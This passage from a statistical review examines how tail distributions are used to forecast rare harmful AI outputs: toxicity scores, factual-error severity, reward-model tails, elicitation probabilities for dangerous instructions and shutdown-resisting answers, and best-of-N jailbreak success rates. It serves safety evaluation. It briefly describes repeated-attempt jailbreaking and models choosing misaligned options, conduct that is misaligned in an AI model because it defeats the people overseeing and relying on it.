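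Horrace and Wang's *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2020) develops a test of whether the tail index is zero or positive. The test shifts and rescales the largest values in a sample to run from 0 to 1, so the result does not depend on the location or scale of the errors. Gaussian and Laplace errors both have an index of zero, which is the null hypothesis, so the test can reject both but cannot tell them apart. It rejected both for the costs of 6,010 American banks between 1998 and 2005, which had heavier tails than either. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) describes a similar limit for power laws. A method that scores forecasts only by their tail index cannot separate two distributions with the same index, however much data it has.

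A positive index does not guarantee a higher risk either. A Student's t distribution with 54 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail and the same excess kurtosis, 0.12, as a Gaussian-Laplace distribution with a share of 0.2. At the same variance, it exceeds six standard deviations once in 18 million trials, compared with once in 6.4 million for the Gaussian-Laplace distribution. The t distribution's tail becomes the heavier of the two only much farther out, at probabilities too small to matter.

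The average overshoot distinguishes the two better. For a Gaussian with the company's mean and standard deviation, it falls from 3.7 points at a threshold of 40 to 2.8 at 50 and 2.3 at 60. For a Gaussian-Laplace distribution with equal shares, it levels off at b, which is 5 points. The company's average of 3.5 at a threshold of 50 has a standard error of nearly one point, so it is only weak evidence against equal shares.

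The fitted index also differs slightly between Gaussian and mixed errors at thresholds that evaluators can reach. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the worst 1% of Gaussian scores tends towards an index of about −0.1, because scores beyond that threshold still fall off faster than exponentially. With equal Gaussian and Laplace shares, the index is about −0.01. Telling these values apart takes several hundred scores from the worst 1%, and therefore tens of thousands of trials.

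### Zhou's test on toxicity scores

No published study appears to have fitted a Gaussian-Laplace or exponentially modified Gaussian distribution to AI evaluation scores. Two papers from June 2026 measure the tails of these scores in other ways and seem to disagree about whether the results are useful.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the tail index adds anything to simpler statistics. Four open models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 text fragments from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts that tend to draw offensive replies. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, gave each completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Zhou looked for two models with the same average severity but different tail indices, and before the full runs fixed five checks that any such pair had to pass:

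- The average scores are practically equal. The 95% interval for their difference must lie within 0.10 of zero.
- The averages of the worst tenth of scores are practically equal, with a limit of 0.20.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
- Moving the threshold by two percentile points in either direction changes each estimated index by less than 0.05.

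A pair that passed would count as a discovery only if its two estimates of the index differed by more than 0.10 and their 95% intervals did not overlap.

The third check comes from a sample-size calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ between two indices, each model needs at least

2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

scores above the threshold. For ξ near zero, this is 393 scores for a difference of 0.2, 1,570 for 0.1 and 6,280 for 0.05. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, the last two figures correspond to 31,400 and 125,600 prompts per model. Zhou's own rule for a discovery is stricter than the test behind this formula. In simulations with about 1,500 scores above the threshold, it detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time, and reached 80% only at a difference of about 0.15.

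Zhou added random noise to Qwen2.5-3B's internal representation of the prompts to see whether this would change the tail. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the estimated tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and every goodness-of-fit test passed. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above each threshold, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.26, so a gap of 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

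The larger runs had a different problem. Their indices were near 0.9, which indicates an extremely heavy power-law tail; at 1 or more, the average would be infinite. A score that cannot exceed 1 can't have a power-law tail. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which uses the peaks-over-threshold method to test search systems, rules out positive indices in advance for this reason. Zhou's goodness-of-fit check rejected the curve for three of the four models. The heavy tails disappeared when Zhou converted each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line.

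| Model | Index on the original scale, worst 5% | Index on the logit scale, worst 1% | 95% interval on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | −0.004 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.055 | −0.23 to 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.099 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21 | −0.179 | −0.27 to −0.09 |

Zhou describes the tails on the logit scale as light, with an index of about zero. All four intervals also contain −0.1, roughly the index Gaussian logits would give at this threshold. The intervals for the two 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models are also compatible with a Gaussian-Laplace tail.

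One pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, passed at first, with indices that differed by 0.139 at the 97th percentile and intervals that did not overlap. But Qwen's index changed by more than 0.05 when Zhou moved the threshold to the 95th or 99th percentile, so the pair failed the fifth check. An analyst who had looked only at the 97th percentile could have published the difference as a finding.

Zhou concludes that the tail index does not separate the four models, but the evidence is thin, as Zhou partly acknowledges. Only one pair of models had averages similar enough to compare, and in the final analysis their indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. That analysis set its threshold at the 99th percentile, which left about 300 scores per model, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's third check requires. 300 scores are too few to rule out a true difference as large as 0.25. The study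 gives good reasons to distrust reports of a difference in tail shape, but it was too small to show that no difference exists.

### Severity has no natural unit

The logit transform removed the heavy tails without changing any output or the classifier's ranking of them. Most of the toxicity scores were tiny, with an average of about 0.003 for Qwen. For such small values the logit nearly equals the logarithm, and the logarithm of a power-law variable has an exponential tail. Conversely, if X has an exponential tail with scale b, then exp(X) has a power-law tail with an index of b. Reed and Jorgensen's model of incomes uses this relationship.

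Changing the unit of a length or a financial loss multiplies every value by a constant, which leaves the tail index unchanged. A severity score usually has no such unit. If a rubric gives a rude reply 10 and dangerous medical advice 50, nobody can say whether the advice is five times as bad. Another evaluator could replace every score with its exponential and still rank the outputs in the same order.

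Suppose the company replaces each score x with exp(x/10). The threshold of 50 becomes 148, and a score of 80 becomes 2,981. The same fourteen outputs exceed the threshold, so the observed failure rate and its confidence interval stay the same. If the original tail is exponential with a scale of 3.5, the new one is a power law with an index of 0.35, and a calculation using that power law gives the same chance of exceeding 2,981 as the original gave of exceeding 80, one in 3.8 million. But an analyst who sees only the new scores and assumes an exponential tail will find that failures exceed the threshold by about 80 on average, and will forecast a chance of about one in 2 × 10¹⁸.

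An evaluator who forecasts beyond the data therefore has to justify the curve and the scale together. The goodness-of-fit check helps within the observed range. Beyond that range, the choice of scale is an assumption about how quickly outputs get worse, and the evaluator can't use the scores to test it.

An upper limit on the scale also hides differences among the worst outputs. Of the Mistral-Nemo completions in the worst 1%, 14% scored above 0.9, and on the original scale the fitted index for this group fell to −1.01. Zhou quotes three of the highest-scoring completions: a violent threat in a story, a football fan's complaint and a report of an argument between passengers. All three scored between 0.995 and 0.998, so ranking them by severity requires another measure.

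When the harm does have a unit, changing the scale can remove the information that matters most. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades shares. If its developers map profits and losses onto a bounded range to avoid heavy tails, the system has no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

### ERRORQUAKE and the severity of factual errors

Wang (2026) tested 21 open models on *ERRORQUAKE*, a benchmark of 10,000 factual questions in eight subjects and five levels of difficulty, all written by a language model. Two other language models graded the severity of the error in each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, using a scale with written definitions. A correct answer gets 0, a wrong year for a major event gets 2, and an answer built around an invented court case or statute gets 4. If the two grades were within one point of each other, the final score was their average.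 Otherwise, a third model resolved the disagreement.

Wang borrowed the Gutenberg-Richter law of earthquakes, under which the number of events falls by a constant factor for each extra point of magnitude. If the slope is 1, errors of at least 3 are a tenth as common as errors of at least 2. The slope equals 0.434/b, where b is the scale of an exponential tail. It measures how fast the tail decays, assuming the tail is exponential, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the tail index.

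The main result is that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% intervals for the slope that did not overlap. This count used human scores; with the language-model graders, it was 31. Wang describes in detail a study in which three people rated 519 answers from 15 models, but does not explain how people scored the 186,521 answers that Wang says produced the more precise slopes. The count of 31 is therefore easier to evaluate.

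Wang's leading example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, whose slopes suggest very different tails. Wang also lists how many errors each model would make per million questions, based on language-model graders' scores for about 4,000 questions.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| Slope | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| Errors of 1.5 or more, per million | 150,125 | 208,218 |
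| Errors of 2.5 or more, per million | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| Errors of 3 or more, per million | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Errors of 3.5 or more, per million | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek has the flatter slope and supposedly the heavier tail, but the two models make errors of severity 3 or more equally often, and Ministral makes more errors at the other levels. The slopes differ because Wang's method chooses a separate starting point for each model. In the full results, the fit starts at a severity of 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so DeepSeek's slope mostly reflects small errors, while Ministral's reflects only large ones. If Ministral's fit also starts at 0.5, its slope is 0.53, which is flatter than DeepSeek's.

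The broader finding still holds despite this problem, but less strongly. With a common starting point of 1.5, 2 or 2.5, between 22 and 38 pairs still have separate intervals, though only two do at 3. Wang also compared the number of errors of 3 or more without fitting a curve, and found significant differences in 58 pairs after correcting for the number of tests. That comparison is the best evidence that two models with the same error rate can make severe errors at different rates.

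### Are the severity tails heavy?

Wang fitted five kinds of distribution to each model's errors. A stretched exponential, which raises the distance in the exponent to a power, fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and an exponential for four. Neither of the other two, a pure power law and a lognormal, fitted best for any model. Wang didn't fit a Gaussian or a Gaussian-Laplace distribution. Wang calls the 17 non-exponential distributions "heavy-tailed", meaning only that they decay more slowly than an exponential over the available scores. Wang also accepts that a scale ending at 4 can't support claims about what lies beyond it.

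The error counts suggest the opposite for most models. If a tail were exponential, the count would fall by the same factor from 1.5 to 2.5 as from 2.5 to 3.5. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the factors are 14 and 22, and for Llama-3.1-8B they are 8 and 50. The second factor is larger for 17 of the 21 models, so their tails fall faster than an exponential over this range. A stretched exponential can also have that shape, and rejecting the exponential does not by itself show that a tail is heavy. Some counts at 3.5 are only one or two answers, and the upper limit of the scale would steepen the decline in any case.

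Unreliable grading adds to the uncertainty. Wang reports an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly, of 0.37 for a single language-model grader, 0.55 for the average of two, and 0.85 for the average of three people. In an audit of 340 answers that the language-model graders had scored 2, a third deserved no more than 0.5, often because the graders had mistaken careful qualifications for errors. On a pilot set of 100 answers, these graders caught every error that a human rated 3 or more, but only 22% of the answers they flagged as 3 or more were that severe. They ranked the evaluated models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets of slopes. Their scores are therefore better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often severe errors occur.

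Wang set pass marks for several checks in advance and reports the failures. Against a pass mark of 0.85, merging the nine severity levels into seven reduced the correlation with the original ranking of models to 0.43, and merging them into five reduced it to 0.16. A correction for overly harsh grading narrowly missed the same mark, at 0.847. Larger models seemed to have heavier tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope, but the correlation became +0.84 when every fit started at 1.5. Rankings that depend this much on the number of levels and where the fit starts would not pass Zhou's check for stability.

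The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhou required models to match in average severity and in the severity of their worst tenth, then looked for a remaining difference in the tail index. Wang required only similar error rates and compared how fast severity falls off. Two models can easily differ in that falloff while having the same tail index. Together, the results support reporting how often errors exceed several severity thresholds, but give little support for summarizing the tail with one fitted number.

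### Predicting severe errors from small ones

Wang also tested whether small errors predict the number of severe ones. Wang fitted each model's slope to its errors on the two easiest levels of questions and used it to predict the number of errors of 3 or more on the two hardest. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but the correlation was 0.44, below the pass mark of 0.75. Only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count, and the other 17 were too low.

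The forecast was off because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and a curve fitted to easy questions can't predict that increase. The slopes were similar, averaging 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones. A Gaussian-Laplace forecast would be off for the same reason if users asked harder questions than the testers did, even if the testers had estimated σ and b perfectly.

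Small and severe errors also seem to have different causes. In the human study, 71% of errors scored 0.5 or 1 were failures to recall a fact correctly, and none were fabrications. Among errors scored 2 or more, 14% were recall failures and 39% were fabrications. This pattern looks more like a mixture of two populations than a sum of two errors, so the rate of small errors may be of little use for estimating the rate of severe ones.

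Zhou also scored the toxicity completions by how improbable each one was under another language model, and found a similar pattern. This score has no upper limit, yet the generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit check for every model. The highest scores came from computer code, website boilerplate and leftover formatting, which had little in common with the ordinary text in the rest of the sample.

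### Tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. Scores from the smaller one, based on Pythia 1.4B, looked approximately Gaussian even for random strings of tokens. For Starling 7B-alpha, they used a Hill estimator. It averages the logarithms of the largest scores relative to a threshold, and settles at the tail index if the tail is a power law. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the estimate never settled, and a plot of the scores against an exponential distribution bent downward, as it would if the tail were lighter than exponential. The evidence from Starling's scores on random strings was ambiguous.

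They also ran an automated search for text that Starling would score extremely highly. The search changed the text piece by piece over 1,000 rounds, but its best result scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. They say that a stronger search might find higher scores. Zhou's logit-scale results are consistent with their conclusion that the tails are light.

The Gaussian and Gaussian-Laplace distributions are both light-tailed, but the difference between them matters for reward models. An exponential part in the grader's error limits how far high scores raise the expected true value. With 16,000 scores, a kurtosis test would fail to detect a Laplace share of 0.1 about seven times in eight.

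## Do exponential-tail forecasts predict unseen failures better than Gaussian ones?

An evaluator who can't identify the shape of a tail can still test a forecast by splitting a very large sample into a small part and a large part, forecasting from the small part, and comparing the forecast with the worst results in the large one. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, did this on the company's Claude models with two forecasts, one that assumed an exponential tail and one that assumed a Gaussian tail.

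### The Gumbel-tail method

The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. In most of the experiments, that behaviour is one fixed sentence of dangerous instructions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the elicitation probability exactly, even when it is far too small to measure by sampling.

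The next step converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

An elicitation probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in a thousand gives −1.93, and one in two gives 0.37. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, but the score has no upper limit, so its distribution can have an exponential tail.

Jones and colleagues then take the ten highest of the m evaluation scores and estimate how often a new query would exceed each one. They don't give the formula, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest score matches their published plot. They plot the logarithm of this exceedance probability against the score and fit a straight line by least squares:

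log S(ψ) = c − aψ.

A straight line on this plot is an exponential tail with scale 1/a. To forecast a deployment of n queries, they extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds. There S equals 1/n, so

ψ(n) = (c + log n)/a.

(The paper prints the intercept in this last formula with the wrong sign.) Converting the score back to a probability shows that −log p falls as n^(−1/a), a power law in the number of queries.

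Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻¹², and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁸. The exponent shrinks from 12 to 8, so on the line it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 5.3 for one query in 10,000 and 3.6 for one in 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 will produce a failure about once in 3,600 tries. A tester who ran each evaluation query once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

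The method is named after the Gumbel distribution. The maximum of many draws approaches this distribution whether the tail is exponential or Gaussian, so extreme value theory gives no reason to prefer an exponential tail to a Gaussian one at the sample sizes testers use.

### A Gaussian fitted to the same scores

Jones and colleagues compare the line with a baseline they call log-normal. It assumes that −log p is log-normally distributed, so log(−log p), and therefore ψ, is Gaussian. They fit this Gaussian using the mean and standard deviation of all m scores, then forecast the expected maximum of n draws from it.

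The study therefore directly compares an exponential tail with a Gaussian one on the same scale, but it fits them to different data. The line uses only the ten highest scores, while the Gaussian uses all the scores, so ordinary queries influence the Gaussian forecast. Some of the line's advantage may come from ignoring those queries. A Gaussian tail fitted to only the ten highest scores would have isolated the effect of shape, but the study doesn't include one.

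### What the two methods forecast

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries that tried to draw out instructions. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against up to 90,000 others. They forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries.
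- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, which they set between 0.1 and 0.9. Whole sentences rarely reach such probabilities, so for this target they used the probability of one key word in the sentence.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n queries runs once.

A separate set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that developers give a model, such as to act as a legal or medical assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as resisting shutdown. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks that option.

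The next table gives the forecasts' mean absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 2 is a factor of 100.

| Target | Exponential tail | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous instructions, frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Dangerous instructions, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answer to one question, worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
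| Misaligned answers over ten questions, worst system prompt | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Misaligned answers, frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The exponential tail did better on every row, but its errors were still large. Its error of 1.7 for the worst query is a factor of 50, compared with a factor of 250 for the Gaussian. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. For the worst query, the exponential forecast was too low 34% of the time and the Gaussian forecast 72% of the time.

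In some cases the two methods did about equally well. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 in deployment, the Gaussian's error for the worst query was 2.10 and the exponential's was 2.15. The exponential's line is fitted to the ten highest scores, which are a tenth of a sample of 100, so it describes moderately high scores as much as extreme ones. With 1,000 evaluation queries and the same deployment, the exponential's error fell to 1.29, while the Gaussian's was 2.03. The methods were also close when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions. Measured in plain probability instead of powers of ten, the Gaussian's error there was slightly smaller, at 0.06 against 0.07, but its forecasts were too low 80% of the time, compared with 22% for the exponential.

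Much of the exponential forecasts' error was noise, while almost all of the Gaussian forecasts' error was bias. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many random evaluation sets, which removes noise but not bias, the exponential's error for the frequency of dangerous instructions fell from 0.80 to 0.38, but the Gaussian's fell only from 3.66 to 3.45. The Gaussian's frequency error even grew with evaluation size, from 3.31 with 100 queries to 4.04 with 1,000. This is probably because the study made these forecasts only for behaviours rarer than one query in m, so larger evaluations were used to forecast rarer behaviours, which are harder to predict.

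In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any output containing the key word as a failure, rather than using a fixed sentence. The exponential forecast of the worst query had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation. The researchers could not fit the Gaussian because too many queries produced no failures, so there is no comparison between the two forecasts in this more realistic setting.

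The study tested only models from 2024. Its deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than its evaluations, and the queries for both came from the same machine-written pool. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the range they tested.

### Small errors in a score, large errors in a frequency

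The Gaussian did much worse on frequencies than on worst queries, even though both forecasts come from the same fitted curve. Forecasting the worst query means finding the score at a fixed probability, while forecasting a frequency means finding the probability at a fixed score. Far into the tail, the curve is so steep that a modest error in the score becomes an enormous error in the probability.

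In a Gaussian-Laplace distribution where each component contributes half the variance, one draw in 100,000 exceeds 5.9 standard deviations. A Gaussian with the same variance puts that threshold at 4.3 standard deviations, which is 28% too low. But the Gaussian underestimates how often a draw exceeds 5.9 standard deviations by a factor of about 5,800, because its tail probability falls by a factor of about 200 per standard deviation between 4.3 and 5.9.

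Using the wrong tail therefore matters much less for estimating how bad the worst output will be than for estimating how often outputs will pass a fixed danger threshold, which is the estimate safety decisions often depend on.

### One forecast too low and one too high

If a severity score has a Gaussian-Laplace distribution, a Gaussian forecast with the same mean and variance will underestimate the probability of very severe failures, because its log-survival curve keeps getting steeper while the true curve approaches a slope of −1/b.

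The straight line errs in the other direction, overstating the risk beyond the highest fitted score. The true log-survival curve is concave, as proved earlier, so the curve minus the fitted line is concave too. Least squares makes the ten differences sum to zero and leaves them with no linear trend, so the difference must change sign at least twice. A concave function can do that only by going from negative to positive and back to negative, after which it stays negative. The curve therefore lies below the line at all scores beyond the highest fitted one.

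The true probability lies between the two forecasts. In the running example, suppose the Laplace share of the company's variance is 0.2, which is compatible with its 14 scores above 50. To leave out chance, suppose also that the ten highest scores have exceedance probabilities of exactly 1/10,001, 2/10,001 and so on up to 10/10,001 under the true distribution. These scores run from 51.9 to 59.5. The exceedance probability falls by a factor of e every 3.3 points on the fitted line, and eventually every 3.2 points in the true tail.

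| | Chance of a score above 80 | Score that one output in ten million exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 20 and standard deviation 10 | 1 in 1 billion | 72.0 |
| True distribution | 1 in 6.4 million | 81.4 |
| Line through the ten highest scores | 1 in 4.9 million | 82.4 |

The true chance of a score above 80 is much closer to the upper end of the bracket. The line overstates it by about 30%, while the Gaussian understates it by a factor of about 160.

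In a real sample the line is far less reliable than this table suggests. A slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of roughly a third or more, enough to change the forecast for scores above 80 by a factor of more than ten. The line's forecast would be about right on average, but in an unlucky sample it could fall below the truth. The Gaussian forecast would vary by only about 30% between samples of 10,000, but it would be far too low. Averaging the line over several evaluations would reduce its noise. Fitting it to more of the high scores would too, but would also bring in a more curved part of the tail.

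The results of Jones and colleagues fit this pattern, with the Gaussian forecasts usually too low and the line usually too high. They also used the line to decide whether a fixed budget would find a worse query by generating many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. In that experiment the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they reached, as the concavity argument predicts. Any tail between Gaussian and exponential would produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that the tail is Gaussian-Laplace. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that with ten scores, placing them at i/(m + 1) makes the line slightly too high on average even when the tail is exactly exponential.

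The forecasts were somewhat useful for choosing between the two models. They identified the better one in 63% of 223 combinations of budget and price, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the two differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### Tails outside the bracket

A power-law tail escapes the bracket because its log-survival curve bends upward, so both forecasts end up too low.

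If the exceedance probability falls with the fourth power of the distance from the centre, an exponential forecast that matches the slope of the log probability at distance d will fall too fast beyond it. From d to 2d, the true probability falls by a factor of 16 and the forecast by a factor of 55. By 4d, the factors are 256 and 163,000, so the forecast is about 640 times too low. The response lengths that Eshra and colleagues measured on Claude Sonnet 4.6 have roughly this kind of tail.

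An evaluator can sometimes restore the upper bound by changing the scale, since the logarithm of a power-law variable has an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues change the scale by taking two logarithms. This worked for their data, but it may not straighten the tail for another model or behaviour.

### Tests on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison between the two tails on newer models, but Schwarzer and Niekum tested the exponential forecast alone on eleven open models from 2025. They used six sizes of Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters, and five of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion. The queries were 85,601 real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, and the elicitation probability was the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word.

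With 44 evaluation prompts, the forecast of the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model, taking the median of 200 random draws for each. The smallest error came from the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and the largest from the one with 27 billion, but neither model family showed a consistent trend with size.

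These figures describe each model's worst case, so they overstate the typical error. The evaluation was also very small, at 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the sample. In a related test on the smallest Qwen3 model, with deployments ten times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. The results still show that the line is not a dependable upper bound on real prompts. The study didn't fit a Gaussian, so it provides no evidence that one would have done better.

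Angell and colleagues estimate each query's probability of a harmful output directly, without choosing a tail, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly relied on a fixed sentence. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries whose probability of a harmful output is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They tested this formula on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using 30% of them to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

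Their test was much easier than the others because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and a random split tends to put rewordings of the same request on both sides. The formula also rules out any elicitation probability higher than the highest one in the evaluation, so it can't replace a fitted tail when the deployment is thousands of times larger.

### Forecasts for repeated attempts

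An attacker can also send variations of one request until the model complies. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast the share of harmful requests that will succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, p, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β.

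A request with chance p resists all N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that still resist,

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share that resists therefore falls as a power of N. The number of successes in a fixed number of attempts has a Beta-Binomial distribution, from which Feng and colleagues estimate α by maximum likelihood. Their preferred forecast starts from the share that resisted the first n attempts and multiplies it by (n/N)^α. If 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should resist 1,000.

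The forecasts used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, for twelve combinations of attack method, target model and automated judge. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors in its table average 1.66.) A simpler method that uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate was off by 12.04 points, mainly because it treats a request that failed all 100 times as one that can never succeed.

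That simpler method is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't test Gaussian tails. The forecast also depends on the lowest elicitation probabilities, because the easy requests succeed early in a long series of attempts, whereas the Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues depends on the highest. The two models are compatible at the high end, because if the elicitation probability p follows a Beta distribution, the score −log(−log p) has an exponential tail.

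A Gaussian may fit better at the low end of −log p, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models −log p as the sum of a Gaussian part that varies between prompts and an exponential part that changes with each random alteration of the prompt. This is close to an exponentially modified Gaussian, except that the scale of the exponential part differs between prompts and can depend on the Gaussian part. The exponential tail is at the high, safe end of −log p, so it makes some attempts unusually unlikely to succeed.

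The logarithm of each prompt's average success rate across the alterations is approximately Gaussian. This makes very low success rates rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts falls faster than any fixed power of N. With the values that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent rises from about 0.5 at 100 attempts to 1.5 at 10,000. The Gaussian model predicts that about 0.4% of prompts remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, compared with about 4% if the exponent stayed at 0.5.

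Biroli reports that the model, fitted to at most 100 alterations per prompt, predicts success rates at 10,000 alterations. The tests covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly used an attack that adds noise to their internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do. Nine of the twelve forecasts by Feng and colleagues were too low, which offers some indirect support because we would expect this if the exponent rises with the number of attempts. However, other departures from a Beta distribution could have the same effect.

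*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that success rates did not form the single smooth distribution that both models assume. Some harmful behaviours succeeded on nearly every attempt, many others succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts. A single Beta distribution couldn't represent this pattern, so the study added a separate group of behaviours with a success rate of exactly zero. Under a Beta distribution alone, every behaviour eventually succeeds, but with the added group, the forecast success rate levels off below 100%. One hundred attempts are too few to tell which is true, because a behaviour that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 90% chance of never appearing in them.

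## When do forecasts from a smooth tail miss severe failures?

A tail forecast assumes that the worst outputs in deployment lie farther out on the same smooth curve as the high scores in the evaluation. The Gumbel-tail method makes this forecast by extending a straight line through the ten highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum split the method's error into several terms, most of which make the forecast too high when the tail is Gaussian or exponential. The term that makes it too low comes from failures that the evaluation never sampled.

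### The terms of the forecast error

Let q(y) be the score that a share e^(−y) of trials exceeds, so that one trial in n exceeds q(log n). If an evaluation has m trials and a deployment has N, the forecast minus the worst score in deployment is approximately

rank term + curvature term − occupancy gap.

A positive total means that the forecast was too high, which is the safer direction.

The rank term exists because ten random scores never lie exactly on a line. The method regresses the log exceedance probability on the score, and scatter in the scores makes the fitted line flatter than the true one, so it falls to a probability of 1/N at a higher score than the true line does. If the tail is exponential with scale b, this bias depends only on the number of scores in the fit and the ratio N/m. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated it for ten scores.

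| Deployment size ÷ evaluation size | Average excess of the forecast over the worst score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28b |
| 10 | 0.79b |
| 100 | 1.53b |
| 1,000 | 2.26b |

The growth from row to row implies that the line overstates b by about 32% on average. If the company in the running example had an exponential tail with a scale of 3.5 points, its forecast for a million trials would be about five points too high on average. The random error of a single forecast is larger than that, so many forecasts would still be too low. The upward bias also depends on fitting few scores. For a deployment ten times the size of the evaluation, the bias turns downward at about 100 scores, so an evaluator who fits 500 scores to reduce the noise loses the safety margin.

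The curvature term comes from any bend in the log-survival curve. The steepness of that curve's fall is the hazard rate, the density divided by the exceedance probability, and the term's sign depends on whether this rate rises or falls. The forecast tends to be too high when the rate rises, as in a Gaussian, and too low when it falls, as in a power law. In a Gaussian-Laplace tail, the hazard rate levels off well past the crossover point, so the curvature term fades.

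These approximations also leave a remainder, which shrinks as the evaluation grows if the tail is exponential or Gaussian. For power laws and scores with an upper limit, the remainder doesn't shrink and can be the largest part of the error.

### A failure mode that the evaluation misses

The occupancy gap appears when the scores come from a mixture and the evaluation contains no trials from the rare population. Suppose 3 in 100,000 of an assistant's trials involve an unusual kind of request that always produces an output scoring 90. The other trials follow a Gaussian with mean 20 and standard deviation 10. The chance that an evaluation of 1,000 trials contains no such request is

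(1 − 0.00003)^1,000 ≈ 97%,

and the chance that a deployment of 100,000 trials contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 95%.

Both happen together about 92% of the time. The deployment contains three of these failures on average.

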